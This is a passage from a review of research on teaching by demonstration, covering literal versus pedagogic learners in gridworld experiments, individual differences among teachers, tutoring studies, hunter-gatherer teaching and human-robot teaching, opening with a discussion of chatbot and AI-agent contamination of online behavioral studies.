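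The main danger to survey answers is that participants will ask a chatbot for help, since copying a question into one takes seconds. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, ranks tasks with a lot of text as the most vulnerable and describes browser-based cognitive tasks as an emerging weak point. A teaching study that relies on written explanations, as the block-machine experiments did, would be more exposed today than one that records routes. Help with a route is harder to get, because a participant would have to describe or photograph each board and then enter the suggested moves, all for a few cents. It is also harder to detect. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an online game study, used a comprehension test and disabled copying and pasting, but acknowledges that these measures do little against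 a chatbot on a second device.

An AI agent can now also play the whole game. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because some response times looked odd. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalyzed the data, found similar patterns in an offline dataset, and argued that building a bot for a single task would not be profitable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted the criticism of their evidence but posted videos of bots performing three behavioral tasks. They had made these bots just by writing prompts, which weakens the argument about profitability.

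In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents do by having four inexpensive AI models attempt ten experiments in a web browser, including a game on a grid with safe and risky blocks. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed all the completion checks, and most failures occurred because the agent declared itself finished too early. The agents were also slow, taking up to about twelve times as long as people to respond. These results are little reassurance, because a stronger model passed 96% of the completion checks, compared with 75% for the cheaper ones, and newer models will probably do better still.

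A gridworld experiment does have the advantage of recording every move and its timing. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* that AI agents matched people's scores on 13 of 30 short tasks but could still be distinguished from people by how they reached those scores.

AI agents that got into a teaching experiment could make the difference between showing and doing look larger, whereas careless participants make it look smaller by ignoring the instruction. An agent is likely to follow the instruction diligently and may have been trained on the published theory of showing, so it could produce textbook demonstrations. A team repeating the experiment could check for this by testing some participants in a supervised room and seeing whether the difference is as large there as online.

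## How much individual teachers differ

A household robot may learn from only one or two people, but most of the results so far are averages over a group. Very different groups can produce the same average. On the three-goal grid, Show participants took the disambiguating path 61% of the time. Everyone could have taken it in about six rounds out of ten, or about six people out of ten could have always taken it while the others never did.

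This matters when a machine watches the same person more than once. Suppose the robot that has to learn whether it is allowed on the grass sees people who are teaching on half of their trips. If grass is allowed, someone who is teaching always walks on it, and someone who is just walking to work uses it half the time. The chance that a given trip is on the pavement is then 1/4.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds that grass is forbidden and sees one person stay on the pavement on three trips. If everyone teaches on a random half of their trips, this would happen with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64, when grass is allowed, so the robot should be 98.5% sure that grass is forbidden. If half of all people always teach and the other half never do, the probability is 1/16, and the robot should be only 94% sure. If the robot knew that this person never teaches, it should be 89% sure. A robot that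 relies on the group average will therefore be overconfident when it watches someone who doesn't teach.

Models of communication often ignore differences between individuals. Franke and Degen, in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, point out that researchers usually fit models of speakers and listeners to data from a whole population, which implies that everyone reasons alike. In 2016, Ho and colleagues fitted their models of doing and showing to whole groups, choosing the parameters that best suited the median participant. Such a fit could look much the same even if a third of the Show group had ignored the request to teach.

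### Fitting each person separately

Milli and Dragan reanalyzed the routes from the colored board to see which model described each person better. The model of doing fit better for 89.7% of the people in the Do condition, but the model of showing fit better for only 70.0% of those in the Show condition.

The paper gives percentages without counts. Ho and colleagues reported 29 people in each condition, and 26 out of 29 matches the figure of 89.7%. No whole number out of 29 gives 70.0%, but 21 out of 30 does, so the Show data may have included one of the two people they had excluded. With these counts, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 74% to 96% for the Do group and 52% to 83% for the Show group. The share of people who teach in the expected way when asked could therefore be anywhere from just over half to more than four in five.

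Some of these labels are probably wrong, since each person played only eight rounds. The method labeled three people in the Do group as teachers, although nobody had asked them to teach. If all three labels are errors, and the method mislabels real teachers at the same rate, about 75% of the Show group were teachers. Milli and Dragan also used the same parameter values for everyone, so a person who taught only a little, or in their own way, could have been labeled literal.

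Their other analysis allows people to fall between the two models. It assumes that before each move a demonstrator follows the model of showing with probability $w$ and the model of doing otherwise:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(a \mid s, R) = w\,P_{\text{showing}}(a \mid s, R) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R)$$

The best single weight for the whole Show group was 0.5, but when each person could have a different weight, the estimates were somewhat bimodal, tending to fall into two clusters. There may therefore be few teachers who are half literal, although the group result alone could suggest that this is typical.

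Another odd feature of the group fit was that a weight of 0.01 or 0.99 described the routes far better than a weight of exactly 0 or 1. This probably reflects the pure models more than how people behave, because a few surprising moves are enough to make a pure model fit very badly. Suppose the model of doing gives a move a probability of one in a million and the model of showing gives it 0.5. With a weight of 0.01 on the model of showing, the mixture gives that move a probability of about 0.005, which is 5,000 times higher than under the model of doing alone. For moves that the model of doing predicts well, the mixture's probability is at most 1% lower.

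In the 2018 observer experiment, Ho and colleagues estimated that demonstrators varied in how accurately observers judged their recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on the log-odds scale. Asking people to teach raised accuracy by 0.40 on the same scale. If the variation between demonstrators is normally distributed and equally large in both groups, a randomly chosen Do participant would be more informative than a randomly chosen Show participant about one time in five.

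### A ranking of demonstrators and learners

Because people differ, any single assumption about them will be wrong for some. Milli and Dragan's theorem compares the two ways such an assumption can be wrong. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff shared by a human $H$ and a learner $R$. This payoff can be either the reward the learner later earns or the accuracy of its guess about the reward function.

$H_0$ is a literal demonstrator, and $R_0$, the literal learner, is the best possible response to her. $H_1$ is a pedagogic demonstrator, who does at least as well as $H_0$ when the learner is $R_0$. The pedagogic learner $R_1$ is the best possible response to $H_1$. The theorem says that

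$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes each inequality in turn:

- $U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0)$ because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so replacing it with $R_1$ can't help.
- $U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0)$ because $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ when the learner is literal.
- $U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$ because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so no other learner can do better with her.

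It follows that $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$. A literal learner with a real teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with someone who is just doing the task. For this to hold, the teacher only has to be no worse than a literal demonstrator, but the learner has to respond perfectly to the demonstrator it assumes.

Milli and Dragan conclude that treating a literal person as a teacher is worse than treating a teacher as literal, and that a literal learner may be the safer choice. The theorem supports this if "worse" means a lower final payoff. It doesn't show that the first mistake loses more than the second, compared with treating the person correctly. The invented payoffs in this table satisfy all three inequalities.

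| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Person who just does the task | 55 | 50 |
| Person who teaches | 60 | 100 |

Here, a learner loses 5 points by treating a literal person as a teacher and 40 by treating a teacher as literal. The second mistake still leaves the learner with a higher payoff (60 compared with 50), but mostly because teachers are better partners for any learner.

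A designer can choose how the machine interprets its users, but not whether they teach. If a share $p$ of users teach, the pedagogic learner is better when $40p > 5(1-p)$, that is, when more than one user in nine teaches. If the two losses were reversed, it would be better only when more than eight in nine did. The theorem doesn't determine either loss or the share of people who teach, so a designer has to estimate them from data.

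### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan gave the human routes to a simulated literal learner and a simulated pedagogic learner. Each learner began with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, and its guess was the most probable one after the route. Accuracy was the share of correct guesses.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner was significantly less accurate with Do participants than the literal learner was with Show participants, who were trying to teach. But the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one when both learned from Show participants. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the pedagogic learner might be a little better, but these data give a designer no reason to prefer it, even for users who have been asked to teach.

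This result is consistent with the theorem. The pedagogic learner was the best response to a simulated teacher, and it beat the literal learner when Milli and Dragan tested it on simulated teachers. Real people behaved differently enough from the simulation to remove the advantage.

Variation between people explains some of this. In simulations where demonstrators followed the model of showing only 70% of the time and otherwise just did the task, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. If the pedagogic learner was nearly always right about the teachers, it was right about the others only about two thirds of the time (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9). The 90% average would then overstate its accuracy for users who just do the task.

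The simulations with mixed demonstrators show the effect of individual differences more directly. When every simulated person had a weight of 0.5, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When Milli and Dragan instead used the weights they had estimated for real individuals, the learner was right 90% of the time, so its error rate more than tripled. This is probably because someone with a weight of 0.5 still makes some informative moves on most routes, whereas someone with a weight near zero makes hardly any.

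But as Milli and Dragan say, this is only part of the explanation. Even at 90%, the pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal one, and with real people it wasn't. They attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the model. Perhaps the pedagogic learner reads too much into missing signals. If it expects a teacher to step on every safe color, it will assume that a color she skipped is dangerous, although she may have thought that two colors were enough or forgotten the third.

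### Better predictions, worse inferences

An obvious remedy is to give the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixture, which predicted the Show routes much better than either pure model, but the learner became no more accurate. (Their introduction describes this as estimating how pedagogic each person is. The test they report uses one weight for everyone, so it doesn't show how well a learner would do if it estimated each person's weight separately.)

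They explain the failure by distinguishing between predicting what people do and inferring what they want, and illustrate the distinction with nine observations. In terms of routes, suppose a person wants either A or B and can go left, through the middle or right. People who want A never go right, and people who want B never go left. Two models of these people differ only in how often someone who wants B takes the middle route. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the observed route, and the probability it assigns to the correct goal if A and B are equally likely at the start.

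| Goal and route | Times observed | Route, model 1 | Route, model 2 | Correct goal, model 1 | Correct goal, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, middle | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B, middle | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B, right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

To score a model's predictions, we multiply its route probabilities over all nine observations. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and model 2 scores (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so model 1 predicts four times better. To score its inferences, we multiply the probabilities of the correct goal. Model 1 gets (1/2)³, or 0.125, and model 2 gets (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148, so model 2 infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but only two observations have a factor of 2/3.)

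Model 2 badly underestimates how often people who want B go right. This makes its predictions very inaccurate but doesn't harm its inferences, since anyone who goes right must want B. The two models' inferences differ only for the middle route, where model 2 favors B, which is correct in two cases out of three.

However, the example also depends on both models wrongly starting with even odds, when B is the goal in six of the nine observations. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it would also score 0.148 if it started with odds of two to one for B. Model 2 does better only because its error about behavior happens to compensate for the wrong starting odds. On the colored board, each person played every reward function once, so even odds were correct and this mechanism can't explain the result.

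The general point holds even when the starting odds are right. A model could describe very well how often people dawdle regardless of their goal, yet be slightly wrong about the few moves that distinguish one goal from another. It would then predict routes better than a model with the opposite strengths, but infer goals worse.

### Individual fits that favor teaching

In 2021, Ho and colleagues also fitted models to each participant's colored-board routes separately and reached a more favorable conclusion about the model of showing. For each participant, they calculated a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the fit improves when the model includes an interest in the learner's beliefs. The model of showing has three extra parameters, so the statistic would average about 3 for people who don't teach.

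The average was 3.47 in the Do group and 13.50 in the Show group. To check whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one. They take this to mean that the model of showing explains more participants in the Show group. A difference in averages alone can't establish that, because a few very strong teachers could raise the average.

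The spread within each group is more informative about individuals. The standard deviation was 4.63 in the Do group, where chance alone would give about 2.4, so a few people may have behaved like teachers. In the Show group it was 8.78. If everyone in that group had taught to the same degree, the usual large-sample approximation would give about 6.9, so their teaching probably varied. One person's statistic has to exceed 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level. Given the Show group's average and spread, roughly a quarter to a third of its members would fall short, depending on the shape of the distribution. That is close to the 30% whom Milli and Dragan found to be better described as literal.

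The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The model of showing can fit the Show group much better overall even if only a majority of the group teaches. The flexible fits also count weak teaching as showing. A woman who makes one small detour per board fits the model of showing if it allows for her caring only a little about being understood, but a fixed model that predicts long loops will describe her worse than the model of doing does. Finally, Ho and colleagues used these fits to test which model better predicts people's moves, while Milli and Dragan also tested whether a learner using the model reaches the right answer.

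The Do and Show groups differed more clearly on the jumper boards, perhaps partly because each person played 16 rounds instead of eight. The average statistic per person, calculated from the reported totals, was 4.5 in the Do group and 32.4 in the Show group. Detecting who is teaching might therefore be much easier for a machine in some tasks than in others.

Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that starts out unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching and infers this, along with everything else, from her route. Its belief that she was teaching was about 9 percentage points higher after a Show route than after a Do route on the colored board, and about 17 points higher on the jumper boards. Both differences were statistically reliable but small for a machine that has to decide whether one person is teaching after one demonstration. It would need to combine evidence from several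 demonstrations, which helps only if she teaches in a similar way each time.

### Does a teaching style last?

None of these analyses shows that a demonstrator would behave the same way again. Each demonstrator took part in one experiment on one kind of board, so a low weight could reflect a lasting habit or temporary tiredness. People may also teach in one task and not in another. Nobody has tested whether the demonstrators who played for points in *Show or Tell?* would also take direct routes on the colored board.

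Researchers could begin with the existing jumper data by fitting each person's first eight rounds and checking whether the fit predicts their last eight. A better test would be to bring the same people back a week later for a different task. With 85 people, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the two sessions.

In research on schoolteachers, *Assessing the Stability of Teacher Behavior* (Rogosa, Floden and Willett, 1984) distinguishes whether one teacher behaves consistently over time from whether the differences between teachers are consistent. If every teacher asks twice as many questions in May as in September, their ranking stays the same although each of them has changed. A machine that learns from one person depends mainly on that person being consistent. The person's rank among other users is useful only if the machine also has information about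 how everyone's behavior shifts.

How stable a teacher seems also depends on which part of her teaching researchers measure. In *One lesson is all you need?*, Praetorius, Pauli and colleagues (2014) analyzed observers' ratings of five lessons by each of 38 teachers. Classroom management and personal support for students were stable enough that one lesson was enough to measure them reliably. "Cognitive activation", getting students to think harder through challenging tasks and questions, varied so much that it would take nine lessons. If the standard for reliability is a coefficient of 0.70, which is common, about a fifth of the variation in single-lesson ratings of cognitive activation reflects lasting differences between teachers.

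Of the three, cognitive activation is probably the closest to choosing an informative example, since both depend on the content and on what the learner already understands. This dependence is a reason to doubt that a machine could classify someone as a teacher after one session and rely on the label afterward. The analogy is loose, though, because a lesson's topic changes from day to day, while someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher may repeat nearly the same demonstration.

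Earlier studies reviewed by Praetorius and colleagues also found mixed results. A 1976 review by Shavelson and Dempsey-Atwood covered 16 kinds of teaching behavior and classed four as moderately stable, including positive and negative feedback. Six were unstable, including teachers' questions. The other six, including how teachers presented content, were stable in some studies and unstable in others. *Issues of Teacher Performance Stability are Not New*, a commentary on later work, describes teachers' actions as not very stable even from one lesson to the next.

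McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, found that mathematics teachers' estimated effects on test scores in five Florida school districts were moderately stable from year to year. This doesn't necessarily mean that their teaching styles were stable, because a teacher can change her methods without changing her results. Two teachers can also have the same effect on scores while teaching in quite different ways.

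### Learners that adapt to the teacher

If teachers differ and may also change, a machine learner could try to adapt during the lesson. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tests a learner that estimates what the teacher thinks it knows and, when the teacher seems mistaken, chooses feedback to correct that belief. People who taught this learner, by showing it cards, gave more informative lessons, tended to finish successfully sooner, and rated its feedback as the most useful.

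Despite these benefits, the number of unnecessary cards did not differ detectably between learners, and teachers did not become measurably more confident. *What Do You Think I Think?* suggests that people taught this learner better without being fully aware of it.

This kind of learner adapts to what a teacher believes instead of estimating how pedagogic she is. That may be more promising, because it doesn't require her to have a lasting style. It also addresses the problem with the block machine, where people chose good examples for a learner who considered fewer rules than real learners did. But a result from one kind of card-teaching task doesn't show that the approach would work for demonstrations, where the teacher has to act out the task as well as choose what to convey.

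*A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) notes that recent Bayesian models of teaching typically describe one teacher and one learner and leave out differences within groups. Its own model includes differences among learners, with a simulated teacher who tracks what each group of students can observe and chooses features to suit them. A machine with many human teachers would need to represent differences among the teachers, recording which signals each one uses and how reliably.

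Because a pedagogic learner needs accurate assumptions about people, Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to focus instead on building machines that are easy to teach. Simple learners may have an advantage because people can more easily work out what they will infer. On the colored board, a user could discover in a few tries that a literal learner takes each route at face value. A learner that constantly revises its opinion of the user might be harder to predict, and so harder to teach.

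## How people teach outside the laboratory

Recordings of ordinary teaching can help answer questions that the gridworld experiments leave open, such as how often people teach, what prompts them and what they give up to do it. They are weaker evidence about causes, because an experimenter can compare people she has asked to teach with people she hasn't, while someone who films a tutor doesn't see what the tutor would have done without a student.

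### What tutors do, turn by turn

*Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) analyzes two sets of tutoring sessions that lasted about an hour each. In 44 sessions, three graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and in 22, ten high school students tutored seventh graders in algebra. The algebra sessions are closer to everyday life, because they include almost all the algebra tutoring that seventh graders at one school received in a month. The research methods sessions were a course requirement, and the tutors were given a card of topics to cover and told not to simply lecture. None of the 13 tutors was an expert, which is normal for tutors in schools.

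Most exchanges followed five steps. The tutor asked a question, the student answered, the tutor reacted briefly, the two improved the answer together, and the tutor checked that the student had understood. For example, one tutor asked what a factorial design is, and the student said it has two variables. The tutor said "uh-huh", began a fuller definition and paused so the student could finish it, then asked whether the student saw the point. Tutors asked about 104 questions an hour and accounted for 80% of all the questions in a session.

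The tutors adjusted to their students, as the laboratory results suggested they would. After a vague answer, they gave a complete one only 8% of the time. They often just said "okay" and waited, and 26% of the time the student then gave a completely correct answer. After an answer with errors, they gave correct or partly correct information 81% of the time, compared with about 60% after other answers. But the tutors were reacting to what a student had just said, whereas the gridworld demonstrators had to guess in advance what a learner would need.

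Real tutors also did little of the example selection that the experiments measure. They took most of their example problems from the textbook or the student's own exam, and the research methods tutors often used the same problems with several students. A prepared agenda of this kind accounted for 67% of the topics, examples and questions in research methods and 79% in algebra. Someone who can choose three good cards to teach a category in an experiment may rarely have to choose examples in practice, because a textbook writer has already done so.

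Only 3% of the tutors' contributions addressed the misconceptions behind an error. Their feedback on errors was also unreliable, as these figures show.

| Student's contribution | Tutor gave positive feedback | Tutor gave negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors | 31% | 24% |
| Vague | 38% | 10% |
| Partly correct | 62% | 7% |
| Completely correct | 78% | 0% |

Suppose a student thinks her answer is equally likely to be completely correct or wrong. If the tutor reacts positively, the probability that she was correct rises to only 72%, or 0.78/(0.78 + 0.31). If the tutor reacts negatively, she can be sure she was wrong, but tutors reacted this way to fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers. Graesser and colleagues connect this with politeness. Tutors often supplied the right answer without mentioning that the student had given a wrong one. Models of showing don't include a teacher's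 wish to spare the learner's feelings.

Tutoring seems to work anyway. In earlier studies, students with tutors did better than students in ordinary classrooms by between 0.4 and 2.3 standard deviations. A review of 52 studies found no significant relationship between tutors' training and how much students learned. Carefully tailored help may therefore not be the main reason tutoring works, which would fit the failed replication of contingent tutoring. The recordings can't show whether this is true, because nobody assigned some students to tutors who diagnosed errors and others to tutors who didn't.

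### What tutors think their students know

When tutors checked a student's understanding, they asked "Do you understand?" or something similar 92% of the time. The replies were a poor guide to what students understood. Students who earned an A in the research methods course said yes 46% of the time, and those who earned a B or C said yes slightly more than 60% of the time. Students with higher exam scores were more likely to say they did not understand. One algebra student denied having any trouble with word problems and then couldn't write an equation for the first one the tutor set. Students' answers to questions about the material were a better guide, since those who more often answered wrongly, vaguely or not at all tended to have lower exam scores (r = −0.52).

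In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) measured tutors' judgments directly. Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing each taught two eighth graders about the circulatory system. Twice during each session, the student drew the path blood takes through the body while the tutor drew what he or she thought the student believed. Equipment failures limited the results to 15 of the 22 pairs.

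When a student's drawing and explanation left out a correct piece of knowledge, the tutor recognized this 63% of the time, but tutors identified only 7% of the students' incorrect beliefs. The researchers also sorted each student's overall picture of the circulation into one of seven types. Tutors identified the type 82% of the time when the student had the correct picture and 15% of the time when the student had any other. These percentages match 30 judgments, 17 of them about students with the correct picture. The tutors were right 16 times, one fewer than if they had always assumed that the student had the correct picture.

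Tutors tended to judge students' understanding better when they were told to prompt the student to explain things and not to give any information themselves. They identified 13% of incorrect beliefs this way, compared with none in ordinary tutoring. Listening more may have helped, but so may practice, because every tutor used this method second, with their second student.

*Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2010) used the same drawing task with 22 new pairs of biology students and seventh graders in Germany. After the session, 36% of the seventh graders had a correct picture of the circulation, but tutors thought that 82% did. The paper's test (χ² = 2.79, p = .09) measures whether the tutors' judgments were related to whether the pictures were correct, not whether tutors overestimated. Only one breakdown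 of the 22 pairs fits the reported numbers: tutors recognized all eight correct pictures and judged 10 of the 14 incorrect ones to be correct. If tutors were equally likely to overestimate and underestimate, ten errors in the same direction would happen about once in 500 times, so the evidence that they overestimated is much stronger than the p-value suggests.

Tutors who judged their students' understanding more accurately had students who understood more (r = .59). Herppich and colleagues take this to suggest that accurate assessment matters for learning, but the correlation could also arise if accuracy had no effect. A tutor who assumes that every student understands will be more accurate about the students who do.

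These tutors resemble the people who taught the block machine, who overlooked rules that a beginner might consider. But the block-machine teachers never met their learners, while these tutors had discussed a text with a student sentence by sentence. Contact with a learner therefore doesn't guarantee that a teacher finds out what the learner believes. This is the clearest conflict between observation and the standard model of showing, which assumes that the teacher knows what the learner will conclude from each action.

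### Is teaching rare in most societies?

All of these tutors worked in schools or universities, or for researchers. Boyette and Hewlett (2017), in *Teaching in Hunter-Gatherers*, note that most of what we know about teaching comes from large societies with formal education. Lancy, in *Teaching*, argues that researchers have mistaken a habit of these societies for human nature. On this view, children elsewhere learn mainly by watching, imitating, playing and helping, and adults rarely teach them. The evidence comes from four successive reviews of accounts by anthropologists and historians, which also describe parents who consider teaching harmful.

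In one of Lancy's examples, researchers gave mothers new toys and invited them to help their young children play. Educated urban mothers joined in, while village mothers tended to go back to their chores and let the child play alone. A request to teach, such as the instruction to "show your partner", may therefore have less effect in some places than it had on American crowdworkers.

Whether Lancy is right depends partly on what counts as teaching. Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, distinguishes three kinds of definition:

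- Mentalistic definitions, common in psychology, require that the teacher intends to help someone learn.
- Culture-based definitions, common in anthropology, take the Western classroom as the model. They look for features such as verbal explanation, a passive pupil and an activity that everyone involved regards as teaching.
- Functionalist definitions come from biology and leave intentions out. In one well-known version, an animal teaches if it changes its behavior only when a naive learner is present, gains nothing immediate from the change, and helps the other to learn.

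Lancy and Grove reported finding only three cases of adults teaching children by explanation in the literature on non-Western societies. But Kline points out that they also described a Warao father who corrects his son's hand as the boy learns to build a canoe, and a master weaver who sits beside an apprentice and demonstrates patterns for him to copy. Lancy and Grove counted neither as teaching, partly because the adults explained little in words, a standard by which no one in the gridworld experiments taught.

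Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, defined teaching much more broadly, as changing one's behavior to enhance someone else's learning. Under this definition, someone who sees a snake and shouts "snake!" is not teaching, because any learning is a by-product of the warning. This distinction is similar to the one between showing and doing. Hewlett and Roulette filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, for about an hour each and counted 169 acts of teaching.

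Their counts for each type of teaching make it possible to apply narrower definitions to the same 10.1 hours of video.

| What counts as teaching | Acts | Acts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in behavior to help the infant learn | 169 | 16.7 |
| The same, without scolding or redirecting the infant | 129 | 12.8 |
| Only demonstrating a skill or drawing attention to it | 71 | 7.0 |
| Only explaining in words | 6 | 0.6 |

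The broadest definition gives a rate 28 times as high as the narrowest, but differing definitions don't fully explain the dispute. Hewlett and Roulette quote an earlier review in which Lancy wrote that teaching is rare in these accounts "even if defined, minimally, as self-conscious demonstration". They reply that anthropologists could easily have missed it. Nearly half of the teaching episodes in the videos lasted less than three seconds, and an observer taking notes on everything that children of all ages do would probably not record them. Forty years earlier, Hewlett had seen Aka parents teach infants to use axes and digging sticks, but he hadn't expected to find so much teaching.

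The videos probably overstate how much teaching happens across a whole day or childhood. Hewlett filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp, and other research that Hewlett and Roulette cite suggests that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children get older. Even in the hours he filmed, infants received an average of 3.8 minutes of teaching and spent over nine minutes practicing skills by themselves. Both sides can therefore be largely right, since brief help is common, at least for Aka infants, while most learning happens without a teacher and sustained lessons are rare.

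The videos also show that the gridworlds cover only a small part of teaching. Demonstrations made up 30 of the 169 acts. In other cases, a caregiver handed an infant a knife or digging stick and watched, moved the infant's body, or gave the infant something to carry across the camp. A model that explains only how a teacher performs the task herself does not account for these acts. Infants immediately copied about 40% of the demonstrations and similar cues, but the researchers did not test what the infants learned.

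Whether people teach may depend on the skill. According to *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, adults taught abstract information, while children picked up visible skills by watching and imitating. This fits the contrast between the colored board and the object game. In the object game, playing well was already informative, and people mostly just played.

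### Teaching adolescents to hunt with spears

The field study that most resembles the Show condition took place in the Republic of the Congo. Lew-Levy, Bombjaková and colleagues (2022), in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill*, asked 17 BaYaka men to take adolescents spear hunting and show them how. The 19 pupils, aged 12 to 20, had named men they would like to learn from. Teachers and pupils wore chest cameras, which recorded 68 hours of video and 1,773 acts of teaching.

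Teaching relied on words much more here than with the Aka infants. Direct instruction accounted for 52% of the acts and demonstration for 13%. The men also told hunting stories, teased pupils for walking noisily, and acted out hunts in which one of them played the animal. The two studies don't conflict, since these pupils were much older and hunting depends on a lot that can't be seen. But the result supports the suspicion that people in the gridworlds relied on their routes because they couldn't speak.

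About 78% of the teaching was of types that Lew-Levy and colleagues classified as costly, because the teacher has to interrupt what he is doing, make an extra effort or monitor the pupil. They based the classification on theory and didn't measure the time or food that anyone lost. No group caught an animal, but without ordinary hunts for comparison we can't attribute this to the teaching. Everyone received a machete at the end of the research, whatever the pupils had learned, so the men taught without a bonus for their pupils' success. But many were related to their pupils and may have had their own reasons to want them to become good hunters.

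Pupils received about a third less teaching with each additional year of age. Among pupils of the same age, those who had speared more animals did not receive detectably less. The number of animals is a rough measure of skill, so the men may have been responding to differences in skill that it missed. Lew-Levy and colleagues also suggest that age is easier to judge than experience. If so, the men may have been doing something similar to the tutors, who reacted to a student's latest answer but seldom worked out the belief behind it. Adjusting to something easy to observe takes much less insight than the model of showing assumes.

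Because the men were asked to teach on these hunts, the video is a poor guide to how often BaYaka men teach unprompted, and no comparison group hunted with adolescents without being asked to teach. A man who stops to examine a track may be teaching or looking for a duiker. Researchers could separate the two by filming the same men hunting with experienced partners and with novices, without asking them to teach in either case. This would also show whether the presence of a novice is enough to make people teach.

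The evidence from hunter-gatherers is also hard to generalize. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of field studies, notes that researchers have most consistently studied two African groups, the San and the Aka, and calls for more work on other continents.

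## People demonstrating to robots and software

People teaching a machine have fewer cues about what it has already learned and how it will interpret their actions than the BaYaka hunters, who could at least see how old a pupil was. Most experiments on how people teach machines ask participants to teach, so they measure how well people teach. A few only tell participants that a machine will learn from their choices, which is a better test of whether people teach machines without being asked.

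### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, worked out which demonstrations are best for a machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning. In two of their four tasks, a robot crosses a map of light and dark gray squares to reach a target, and the learner must infer the penalty for each shade. The teacher can choose where the route starts, but every demonstration must then follow the best route under the true penalties, without detours to teach the learner more.

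Suppose a dark square uses ten times as much battery power as a light one, as in one of the tasks. From one starting point, the robot can cross two dark squares or go around them over six light ones. It goes around, so a dark square must use at least three times as much power as a light one. From another starting point, the way around two dark squares is 18 light squares long. The robot still goes around, so a dark square must use at least nine times as much. A starting point is most informative when the detour is only just worth making.

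The algorithm that Cakmak and Lopes designed applies this reasoning to any number of features. If the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it could have taken action $b$, the weights $w$ on the features must satisfy

$$w^{\top}(\mu_{s,a} - \mu_{s,b}) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu_{s,a}$ counts how much of each feature the robot will encounter after taking action $a$, with later encounters counting for less. The algorithm generates many random sets of weights and looks for the demonstration that rules out the most sets. It then repeats the search with the sets that remain. On the two tasks with gray squares, a simulated learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well when the starting points were random. On the other two, which involved choosing between two targets, it needed about eight times as many.

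Cakmak and Lopes then paid workers on Mechanical Turk 25 cents to teach one of the four tasks. When a worker clicked on a square, the software drew the best route from there, so workers could not make mistakes along the way. Some workers chose starting points without help, while others first read advice based on the algorithm's choices. Those without help fell short of optimal teaching, and the advice made demonstrations more informative. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) later proposed the same general approach of using teaching algorithms to improve human teaching in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*.

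The workers without advice may still have been teaching, because someone can try hard to be informative and miss the best starting point. These results show that people can teach without giving up any efficiency. The gridworld demonstrators had a fixed starting point, so they could add information only by changing their route.

### Machines that respond to the teacher

Feedback during the lesson can also help a teacher. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tested this with three groups of 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each person taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a sudoku-like puzzle with tokens of three colors, three shapes and three sizes.

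In each of up to 25 rounds, the participant placed three tokens in front of the robot and described in at most ten words what she meant to teach. The robot ignored the description and learned "blue" if all three tokens were blue and "unique colors" if all three had different colors, but participants had to discover this. After every fifth round, the robot filled in the puzzle grid using what it had learned.

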